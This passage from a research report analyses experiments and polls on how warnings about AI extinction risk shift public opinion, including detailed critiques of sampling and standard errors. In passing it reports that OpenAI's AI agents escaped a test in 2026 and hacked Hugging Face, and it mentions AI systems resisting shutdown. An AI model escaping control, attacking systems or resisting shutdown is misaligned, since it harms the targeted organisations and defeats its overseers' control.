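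News also differs from a laboratory list because it can add evidence when it repeats a warning. Experimenters add no information when they repeat a statement, so any increase in belief is a mistake in reasoning. When Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon, the public heard a similar warning again but also learned that a second specialist held the view. Reports that some 700 AI agents had broken into another company gave readers a new fact. Someone who became more worried after each story may have been responding to evidence, repetition or both, and her answer to a pollster would be the same in all three cases. To separate the effects of evidence and repetition, an experimenter would have to give one group the same report several times and another group several independent reports.

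Apart from Nyhan and colleagues, the researchers who ran the panels asked mainly what people favoured or felt. Participants in this section's experiments were never asked to explain a claim in their own words or to say what would follow from a policy, so the results can show that a message lasted but not that anyone understood it.

The large jump at the second hearing occurs when a claim is still nearly new to people, and by late 2026 the claim that AI could cause human extinction was no longer new to many. An experiment that shows these people one more warning measures the effect of repetition at a stage when each further exposure adds little. A small effect would therefore not show that the earlier warnings had no effect.

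## Experiments that gave people information about AI risk

Experiments on AI risk information nearly always give participants the information once and measure their responses the same day. They can show how much people's risk estimates, worries and policy views change after one warning, but not the effects of a year of headlines. If a control group gets no warning, researchers can also tell how much of the change the warning caused.

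### One article or one video

In December 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, a campaign group called the Existential Risk Observatory began testing whether news coverage alerts people to the danger from AI. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* (Georgiadis) describes a test with 500 adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Ten groups of 50 answered questions, read one article or watched one video, and then answered the same questions again. The articles and videos included a 500-word explainer from Vox and a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie.

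Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% before the article or video to 20.3% afterwards. Both times, they also listed the three events they thought most likely to cause extinction. The share of a group that ranked AI higher the second time, or named it for the first time, ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the article or video, and averaged 40%.

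The 40% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because the scoring counted rises in AI's position on people's lists but did not subtract falls. If people's lists vary each time they are asked, some will place AI higher by chance, and Georgiadis's method counts all of these as successes. The average estimates don't have this flaw. But someone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction will probably name AI when asked what could cause extinction, whether or not they believe it could.

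The Existential Risk Observatory ran a second round in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven new items, and added a question about concern on a scale from 0 to 10. Concern rose by 0.7 points after a Fox News video and by 1.5 after items from CNN and The Economist. The average extinction estimate rose by about 4 percentage points for the two weakest items and by 11 for the strongest, a Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted AI development shut down. The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade people more, since over 80% of participants expressed some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News groups. Its own results on this are mixed, because the Fox News video raised the extinction estimate about as much as The Economist did. The items also differed in who spoke and what they argued.

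In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts about catastrophic AI risk. He didn't ask about their views beforehand, but asked them afterward whether the reading had changed their concern and their views on federal regulation. 79% said they were more concerned, and 81% said they were more supportive of regulation. Participants spent an average of three minutes on the whole survey. Wilson concludes that public opinion on AI risk is highly tractable.

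Wilson's design can't support that. People are poor judges of how much a text has changed them, and some may have answered "slightly more concerned" out of politeness. Three of the five possible answers were degrees of "more", one was "no change" and one was "less", so respondents could easily guess which result he hoped for. Twenty of the 100 respondents were his friends and family. A story about people gradually losing control of AI scored highest of the four texts, but the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

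### The Harvard event of March 2026

A public lecture exposes people to much more information than an article does. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a book talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had gathered beforehand. One was that large language models learn from human writing and may therefore interpret human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

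For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares had attendees answer the same anonymous questions on their phones before and after the event. They adapted one question from the 2023 researcher survey's question on extinction or disempowerment, and told people to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares gave each range the value of its midpoint. They matched the before and after answers of 89 people.

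The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but a few people near the middle can produce that change by moving up one range. Average confidence in the estimate rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. The share who agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

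The results differed a great deal according to how much people had heard about the subject before:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

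One more person had heard nothing at all. The more familiar attendees gave about the same estimates as the less familiar ones before the event, but lower estimates afterwards.

None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better placed to engage with the objections, but they rightly call the finding tentative. Of the people who had heard a great deal, 22% moved up. If experts were equally likely to move up, there would still be about an 8% chance that none in a group of ten did, so the result could be due to chance in a small sample.

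The pattern among the rest is harder to dismiss, but attendees rated their prior familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just heard an hour of surprising arguments might decide she had known only "a little" before, while someone who heard nothing surprising might decide she had known "a great deal". People who changed their minds would then tend to rate themselves as less familiar, and some of the gradient would appear even if real prior knowledge made no difference.

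Confidence also rose most among those with little familiarity, by 0.80 points against an average of 0.30. Kestin and Soares take this rise in confidence as additional evidence that people were updating their beliefs, since those who changed their estimates tended to become more confident in them. Confidence is weak evidence of learning, though, as the overconfident rereaders in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment showed. No question at Harvard tested comprehension, so it is impossible to tell from the answers whether a newcomer who moved from 30% to 50% followed the argument about why a capable system would resist shutdown or simply noticed that a well-informed man on the stage was very worried.

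The study also had no control group and no later survey. Without a control group, it is impossible to tell how many people would have changed their answers anyway when asked again, or did so because they felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and about half of them are missing from the matched results. Forty people answered only the first survey. If some of them left early because the talk did not impress them, the figures overstate its effect. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, so he had an interest in finding that such events work. However, the authors list most of these problems and report that the experts' answers shifted against the authors' own position.

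### Warnings compared with no warning

The largest controlled experiments showed people much less material than the Harvard talk did. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments from the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, with 1,500 from Britain. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see five headlines with their opening lines or, in the control group, no headlines. Each set of five covered a single topic, which was either AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its present harms, or its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the comparison.

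Reading five alarming headlines about extinction modestly raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. When Hoes and Gilardi asked the same question on a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31 and no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

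It is also a bit unclear which belief changed, because the question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realised that this wording may mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and they added separate questions for each. Someone who has just read that AI might wipe out humanity could well rate AI as more capable of doing so without thinking it any more likely to happen.

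Longer texts seem to have larger effects. In a May 2024 experiment with about 3,000 Americans, some participants read a mock news article of about 400 words on either the dangers or the benefits of AI, while a control group read only a one-sentence definition. The article on dangers was mostly about errors, surveillance, lost jobs and worse schooling, not extinction. On seven-point scales, it made people's expectations of AI's effects 0.80 points more negative, lowered support for developing AI further by 0.67 points, and raised the importance they attached to federal regulation by 0.21 points. The article on benefits made expectations 0.40 points more positive and did not reduce support for regulation.

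An earlier American experiment used single-sentence messages and found a much smaller effect. Support for developing AI was 58% with no message, 59% after a hopeful sentence and 55% after a sentence warning that AI could, among other things, end humanity. The difference between the two experiments can't be confidently attributed to the length of the text (one sentence versus 400 words), because the texts also differed in content and the experiments took place at different times. Most people had never used a chatbot when the single-sentence experiment was run.

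The 2024 experiment also has a flaw. The researchers removed anyone in the two article groups who spent less than 30 seconds on the page, but they could not do the same in the control group, which had no article. People were assigned to the three groups at random, but the researchers then removed impatient people from only two of them. If impatient people hold different views about AI, part of the measured effect comes from their absence. Many more of them would have to be missing to explain an effect of 0.80 points than one of 0.21.

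### Timelines, expert opinion and counterarguments

Much of what the public hears about AI risk is either a forecast or the name of someone who is worried, and neither seems especially persuasive.

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of forecasts in an experiment with 2,440 American adults (UC Merced, 2025). They told people that transformative AI, meaning systems that could automate a large share of human work, might cause job losses by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060, and told a control group nothing. They ran the survey in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, so the nearest date was about two years away. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that the shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but did not meaningfully change when they expected the losses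 to come, or how far they supported retraining or a universal basic income.

A forecast about jobs made people slightly more worried, even though they did not adopt it. This study separates concern from belief more clearly than most studies do, and it suggests that rising worry may not mean people have taken in the facts. The result may not apply to extinction, because people have direct evidence about their own jobs that they lack about extinction.

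The results on expert opinion conflict. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, which the organisation calls a casual survey, Americans read various arguments for AI risk. They rated every argument, including a control, between 2 and 3 for how compelling it was. The arguments that most raised their estimates of the danger were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, for instance because events move too fast or people misuse very powerful tools. Arguments about dangerous new AI agents ranked lower, and the argument from expert opinion ranked last. By contrast, Wilson's text on experts' views ranked second of his four, though the differences between his texts may be due to chance.

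Citing experts might fail to raise people's estimates even when people trust the experts, because their estimates may already be higher than the experts'. Before seeing any information, Georgiadis's participants put the chance of extinction from AI at 13.5% on average, while the median AI researcher said 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Someone who starts at 13.5% and learns the researchers' median has some reason to lower their estimate. Studies that count only increases as success cannot detect that this person has learned something true about expert opinion.

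Counterarguments matter at least as much as the choice of argument. A reader of the AI Impacts survey noted in a comment that adding counterarguments "dramatically reverses the sign" of the effect, and suggested following each counterargument with a response to see whether the sign flips back. If it does, these respondents were mostly following whichever side came last. Nearly all the other studies presented only one side. Kestin did put objections to Soares at Harvard, but Soares was there to answer them.

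People who already know the arguments on both sides hardly change their views, even after much more exposure to those arguments. In one forecasting project, sceptics of AI risk and people worried about it held online discussions and video calls to work out why they disagreed. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's went from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to arguments made during the project. Similarly, most of Harvard's ten experts did not change their answers.

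### Whether readers' picture of AI became more accurate

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing understanding, though that was not its main aim. Critics of AI coverage complain that phrases such as "how they think and make decisions" mislead people into imagining that AI has a mind. Between January and May 2026, the researchers gave paid American volunteers seven or eight pages of articles about large language models or recommendation systems. One version used such language, and the other described the same facts without it, for example by replacing the phrase above with "the mechanisms behind them".

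The wording made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. For 12 of the 13 outcomes, the data favoured no difference between the two versions, and the result for the other was inconclusive. Critics may still be right about other harms of such language, but it did not quickly change people's views on who is responsible for AI's mistakes, whether safety tests work or whether AI will replace workers.

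To check that a reading session could change people's views, the researchers gave another 100 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts about catastrophic risks and major harms, and kept 97 for the analysis. After reading, these people had a much worse view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000) and less faith in safety testing (Bayes factor of 37). The evidence was inconclusive on whether they changed their minds about humans losing control of AI, which is central to most warnings of catastrophe. The questions on that subject differed before and after, which adds noise. The clearest change was in readers' general opinion of AI, and it is much less certain that they changed their minds about how a disaster might happen. This test also had no control group, and Hou and colleagues compared people's answers only with those they gave before reading.

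Participants took a reading test after each article. The researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine answers right, and did not report comprehension as a finding. The test shows that people could answer questions about a page they had just read, but not whether they could explain it a week later or apply it to a new claim.

In FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), people defined AI in their own words before and after reading a definition that the researchers supplied. Few other studies have looked at what people could put into words. At first, some wrote that AI imitates human intelligence, some that it is computation, and some that it is a sentient, autonomous entity. The two most effective definitions helped people see that AI detects patterns in data and made them focus less on sentience. When asked directly, only 21% said that their understanding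 had changed, whereas 79% of people in Wilson's study said that they were more concerned after reading for three minutes. The questions and samples are too different for a strict comparison, but concern may be easier to change than understanding, or people may at least be more likely to say that it has changed.

People can understand what AI is without understanding its risks. For example, a person may know that language models detect patterns but not why anyone thinks that is dangerous.

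### Leading with extinction or with present harms

A campaign that can hold people's attention only briefly has to choose what to tell them. People who work on bias, deepfakes and job losses have complained since 2023 that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, and that it suits technology companies to have the public worry about the distant future. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public assesses risk, disputes a version of this argument from the editors of *Nature*. It quotes them as writing that "[f]earmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and asking for discussion of actual risks instead.

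Hoes and Gilardi tested whether worry about existential risks from AI crowds out worry about its present harms. They found little sign that it does. In the first experiment, extinction headlines made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. In the second, people who saw extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which fell just short of statistical significance after correction. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants in every group of that experiment, including those who had just read about extinction, also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

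*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on these results, argues that claims about one concern displacing another are usually false. The commentator also notes that Hoes called extinction fears "sci-fi doom" when announcing the paper, so any bias she had probably ran against them. Hoes put the conclusion more carefully to the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

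The experiments only partly answer the objection. People can rate both extinction and harms such as deepfakes as serious risks, but the critics are at least as worried about competition for limited space on newspaper front pages, time in parliamentary committees and money from foundations. An hour of hearings on extinction may well replace an hour on deepfakes even if every voter cares about both, and surveys of individual concern can't show whether it does.

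Some people who believe in the extinction risk argue against leading with it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that logic and leading experts support the risk, but that talking about it does not get the public to act. It gives three psychological reasons: people defend themselves against reminders of death by minimising or rejecting them; they underestimate exponential growth, so an account of AI rapidly improving itself feels unrealistic; and they find it hard to engage with a danger that has no connection to their own lives. The paper also reports that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the best-known public warnings, whereas searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

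In October 2025, a study tested 18 messages about AI risk on 1,063 Americans, with three messages each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, because they tend to rate everything highly on ordinary scales. Respondents found the messages about jobs most compelling, followed by those about children. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of the six themes.

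The ranking seems sound, but it only compares the six themes with one another, so one would come last even if all six were persuasive. Nobody measured whether the messages changed anyone's beliefs or led anyone to sign a petition or write to a representative. The message people find most compelling may not be the one that makes them act. In Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the risk to politics.

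The claim that people reject reminders of death also fits poorly with the other experiments. If most people dismissed talk of extinction to protect themselves, their risk estimates should have stayed the same or fallen after they saw Georgiadis's articles and videos or Hoes and Gilardi's headlines, but the estimates rose. People might accept the warning at first and dismiss it later, but no one has tested this. The message test also took place before the attack by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026. An AI system escaping its makers' control was still hypothetical to most people in 2025 and is less so now.

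The argument for naming extinction risk directly is partly ethical. In a discussion under the summary of Georgiadis's study, one reader did not want success to mean that more people "have a new nightmare to stress them out". Someone on the project's side replied that people have a right to know. He compared AI risk to climate change, and said many of his acquaintances would have been furious to learn that anyone had kept that danger from them in the 1990s.

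There is also a practical case for leading with present harms. Trippenbach and colleagues expect that alarm about jobs and children will create demand for structural measures that also reduce the extreme risks. It may, but a parent who has read about chatbots and suicide may well want age limits, which do nothing about a frontier model that resists shutdown. If Dana came to support licensing for frontier AI companies because she feared for jobs at her school, a pollster would count her as a supporter, but she would know no more about loss of control than before. A campaign that leads with present harms may be the better way to raise salience, but it is a poor way to increase public understanding of the extreme risks because it doesn't mention them.

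### Dose, delay and comprehension

The table lists the main studies by what they can show about repeated exposure. None reports a follow-up on a later day.

| Study | What each person received | Compared with | Answers collected | Comprehension tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgiadis, 2022 | One article or video | Own earlier answers | Before and after | None reported |
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2023 | One article or video | Own earlier answers | Before and after | No |
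| Wilson | One text, about three minutes | Readers of three other texts | After only | No |
| Kestin and Soares, 2026 | One event, about an hour | Own earlier answers | Before and after | No |
| Hoes and Gilardi, 2024 | Five headlines in one sitting | Control group without headlines | After only | No |
| Mock news articles, 2024 | One article, about 400 words | Control group with a definition only | After only | No |
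| Menon and Zhang, 2024 | One forecast | Control group without a forecast | After | None reported |
| Trippenbach and colleagues, 2025 | 15 sets of four messages | The other messages | During | No |
| Hou and colleagues, 2026, main groups | Seven or eight pages | Readers of the other wording | Before and after | Only to exclude people |
| Hou and colleagues, 2026, "Doomsday" packet | Excerpts from three articles | Own earlier answers | Before and after | Only to exclude people |
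| FrameWorks Institute | One definition of AI | Own earlier answers | Before and after | Own written definitions |

The missing follow-ups matter because persuasion on other subjects often fades within weeks. According to the summary of Georgiadis's study, about half of such effects tend to persist, but that figure comes from other research and was not measured in the study. It looks high compared with the results of the experiments on politics and climate science.

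No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to hear about AI risk once, several times or many times. Participants in the message test saw each message about three times on average (60 showings of 18 messages), but Trippenbach and colleagues did not vary the number of repetitions or look at its effect. Hou and colleagues say that gradual, continued exposure to human-like descriptions of AI might have effects that their single session missed.

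Two sets of results come closer to comparing different amounts of exposure. The Existential Risk Observatory plotted the length of its articles against the share of readers who ranked AI higher afterwards, and the share was somewhat higher for longer articles. However, a Washington Post article had a much smaller effect than a Salon article of similar length, and one exception matters a lot when there are only a handful of articles. Longer articles also contain more arguments, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of repeating the same information.

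The other comparison is between people with different amounts of earlier exposure. If AI warnings follow the curve from the trivia experiments, people who have heard the least should change their views the most, as happened at Harvard. The Observatory's two rounds don't show this pattern. The share of participants who named AI as an extinction threat before seeing any material rose from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023, a period when ChatGPT was constantly in the news. (The Observatory calls this growth of 178%, but it is 78%.) If the curve applied, the April items should have had less effect. Instead, the average estimate rose by 6.8 points in the first round and by between 7 and 8 points in the second, based on an average of the approximate figures for its seven items. However, the two rounds used different items, and 12.3% is still a small minority, so most participants in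 April 2023 may also have had little earlier exposure.

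## Tracking polls: how opinion on AI risk has moved

No experiment has followed people through several years of AI warnings, but pollsters surveyed the public about AI throughout those years. Most pollsters use repeated cross-sections, putting the same question to a new sample each time. The results can show whether opinion moved and by how much, but it is much harder to tell from them whether the warnings were the reason.

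The samples vary in quality. For a probability sample, a pollster picks people at random, for instance by writing to randomly selected addresses, while an opt-in sample consists of people who signed up to take surveys. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five recent American surveys and excluded opt-in polls. He cites one opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a probability sample, 3% agreed.

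Several pollsters recruit a large pool of people at random, which they call a panel, and draw on it for every survey. They usually publish only the overall percentages for each wave, so readers can use these polls only as cross-sections, even if some of the same people answered in more than one wave.

Two older polls give a rough baseline. *Additional data analysis results*, an appendix to a 2019 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers a June 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans who rated 15 global risks. On average, they put the likelihood of harmful consequences from AI at 45%, level with synthetic biology and below the other 13 risks. They also expected AI to have less impact than any other risk except a failure to address climate change. In May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT, 61% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten the future of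 humanity, and 22% disagreed. Alarm probably grew between the two polls, but they can't be used to measure the increase, because respondents rated the likelihood of unspecified harm in the first and agreed or disagreed with a statement about humanity's future in the second.

### Concern since 2021

Pew Research Center has the longest series that repeats a single question. The question asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The table gives the percentage who felt more concerned than excited, from Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Each party includes the independents who lean towards it.

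| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Republicans | 45 | 45 | 59 | 55 | 50 | 49 |
| Democrats | 31 | 31 | 46 | 46 | 51 | 56 |

Nearly all of the overall rise came between the 2022 and 2023 waves, as ChatGPT became widely known. The average has hardly moved since. The share who felt more excited than concerned fell from 18% in 2021 to 10% in 2023 and was 9% in 2026. Comparisons with 2021 need a little caution because that year Pew prefaced the question with a short definition of "artificial intelligence computer programs", as Roser notes.

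Average concern levelled off after its initial jump because Democrats became 10 points more concerned and Republicans 10 points less, and the two changes cancelled out. The same thing happened in Kahan's nanotechnology experiment. The jump and plateau resemble the dose curve from the trivia experiments, where the first repetitions have most of the effect, but that explanation doesn't fit the party results. If everyone had simply heard enough about AI by 2023, both parties should have levelled off.

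Party loyalty is a plausible reason for the split. President Trump favours rapid AI development, and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that he has called warnings about AI a "hoax". Democrats' concern was 46% in both 2023 and 2024 and rose only after he returned to office. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, but did not change significantly among moderates in either party. Republicans' concern had already started to fall by 2024, however, so Trump's return to office can't explain all of the split.

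The trend also differs by age. Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026) reports that concern among Americans aged 18 to 34 rose from 40% to 55% between 2024 and 2026, while it held steady or fell among older people.

### Before and after the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Early in September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with his warning about extinction, and Evan Hubinger backed him. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to coordinate the speed of AI progress. OpenAI's chief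 executive agreed.

The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters story on a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, reports that 69% of Americans said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. If opinion responds strongly to warnings, it should have moved that month.

Three of the best surveys were last conducted too early to reflect any of this. Gallup and Bentley University polled in May and Pew in the last week of June. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania finished on 19 July, the day before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 41.9% of respondents in February and March expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 39.5% in June and July, a difference well within the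 margin of error. Pew's 52% predates the attack, so it does not measure the public's reaction to the rogue agents.

The Quinnipiac University Poll is a better test because it asked the same question in March and September. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, puts the figure at 53% and describes it as little changed.

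In September, 39% of Reuters/Ipsos respondents said AI was having a negative impact on society, up slightly from 36% in August and the highest share since the question was first asked in March. The August poll came after the attack on Hugging Face, so the 36% would already include any effect of the attack. The comparison covers only the weeks between the two polls, which included Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay.

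The headline of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), published the same week, described a faster change. The parties were again far apart, with 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considering the risks of AI very serious.

Other polls from the autumn show the level of concern but not how it has changed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of respondents to a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC thought AI was developing too quickly, and 8% too slowly. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% said AI was bad for society, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems,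 and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Cyberattacks already ranked near the top of the list of risks in the GovAI survey in 2018, with an average likelihood of 68%, so the hacking figure may not be a response to the Hugging Face incident.

The Existential Risk Observatory has also run polls before and after the attack. It asks people to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years and counts the share who name AI. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that this share rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in August 2026.

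| Series | Question | Newest wave | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life? | 22–28 June 2026 | Probability panel, 3,488 | More concerned: 37% in 2021, 52% now |
| Gallup and Bentley University | View of AI, with a middle answer | 4–11 May 2026 | Probability panel, 3,270 | Positive view: 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's impact on the US over ten years? | 16 June–19 July 2026 | Probability panel, 1,320 | Negative: 41.9% in winter, 39.5% now |
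| Existential Risk Observatory | Three likeliest causes of human extinction? | August 2026 | Opt-in (Prolific), 300 | Named AI: 7% in 2022, 34% now |
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI's impact on society? | Ended 20 September 2026 | Online, 1,277 | Negative: 36% in August, 39% now |
| YouGov for The Economist | How serious are AI's risks? | 18–21 September 2026 | Opt-in panel | Very serious: Democrats 53%, Republicans 29% |
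| AP-NORC | Is AI developing too quickly? | 24–28 September 2026 | Probability panel, 2,140 | Too quickly: 64% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | More harm or more good in your daily life? | Released 30 September 2026 | Random phone numbers, 1,397 in March | More harm: 55% in March, 53% now |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | Is AI good or bad for society? | 9–13 October 2026 | Probability panel, 2,545 | Bad: 57% |

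The levels in the last column are not comparable across rows, largely because the answer options differ. Only changes within a row show how opinion has moved.

### How much of the movement could be chance

Two random samples from the same public will give slightly different percentages even if nobody has changed their mind. The standard error tells us how large such differences typically are. For a change between two independent samples it is

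standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes. Reuters/Ipsos questioned 1,277 people in September. If the August sample was about as large, the calculation is

√[0.36 × 0.64/1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61/1,277] = 0.019

or 1.9 percentage points. The rise of 3 points is therefore about 1.6 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about 12% of the time. Pollsters normally want a change of about two standard errors before they call it statistically significant.

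The published percentages are rounded, so the unrounded rise could be anything from just over 2 points to just under 4, or roughly 1.0 to 2.1 standard errors. The formula also assumes simple random sampling, but pollsters give some respondents more weight than others to match the population, which makes the results less precise. The design effect measures this loss. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports a design effect of 1.67, which means its 1,320 respondents give about as much precision as 790 from a simple random sample. With the same design effect, the Reuters/Ipsos rise would be only 1.2 standard errors.

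It also means little that the September figure was the highest since March. If Reuters/Ipsos asked the question monthly, it had seven readings, and the latest would be the highest about one time in seven even if opinion had not changed.

If Quinnipiac's September sample was the same size as its March sample of 1,397 people, the 2-point fall is about one standard error, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of nearly 6 points to a rise of nearly 2. With a design effect like Annenberg's, the upper end would be a rise of about 3 points. The Quinnipiac and Reuters/Ipsos results are therefore compatible with each other and with a small increase in negative views, but hard to reconcile with a large one.

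But neither pollster asked quite the right question. A person might conclude from the attack on Hugging Face that AI agents are dangerous and still expect AI to be useful in her daily life. In September, Quinnipiac did ask whether people were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 73% of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned. There is no earlier reading of that question to show whether the figure rose over the summer.

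The Observatory's question is closer to the danger that Coxon and Hubinger warned about. With 300 people in each wave, the rise from 24% to 34% is about 2.7 times its standard error of 3.7 points. If the samples were random, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. But they weren't random, because the Observatory recruits through Prolific, whose volunteers may follow technology news more closely than other people do. The standard error measures only random sampling error, and a Prolific sample ten times larger would have the same bias. If the bias stayed constant, the trend could still be right even though the level was wrong, but nobody has checked whether it did.

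Otto, who reported the Observatory's December 2025 wave, called it a rough measurement, noted that some participants don't take the questions seriously, and did not consider the 24% very meaningful by itself. The coding rule adds some noise, because "robots" and "computers" count as naming AI while "technology" does not. Each list also has only three places, so if fewer people think of pandemics than in 2022, AI can take the free place without anyone having become more worried about it.

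The title of the latest post also claims that the curve is steepening. Awareness rose by 9 points in the 20 months before December 2025, or 0.45 points a month, and by 10 points in the next eight months, or 1.25 a month. The difference between those two rates is only about 1.4 standard errors, since both depend on the same December reading and the samples are small. The overall rise since 2022 is much more secure. It comes to 27 points, or nearly nine standard errors, even if the first sample had only 300 people. (It was probably larger, because the first two readings match the answers people gave before reading anything in the Observatory's experiments, which had 500 and 350 participants.)

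The rise Pew measured between 2022 and 2023, from 38% to 52%, would be about 12 standard errors if both samples were as large as the 2026 one. No change in general concern measured in 2026 is nearly as large. The summer's events may have led more people to connect AI with extinction, as the Observatory believes, without much changing their overall opinion of AI.

### Concern without salience

Voters can consider a danger serious without ranking it among their top issues. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not list AI among their top two issues.

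Since 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without ranking AI in their top two issues, about 2% both expected extinction and ranked AI. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among the other 73% of voters, roughly 5% ranked AI in their top two, or about 4% of all voters. Rounding makes these figures imprecise, but voters who said AI would probably end humanity were apparently hardly more likely than anyone else to call it a top issue.

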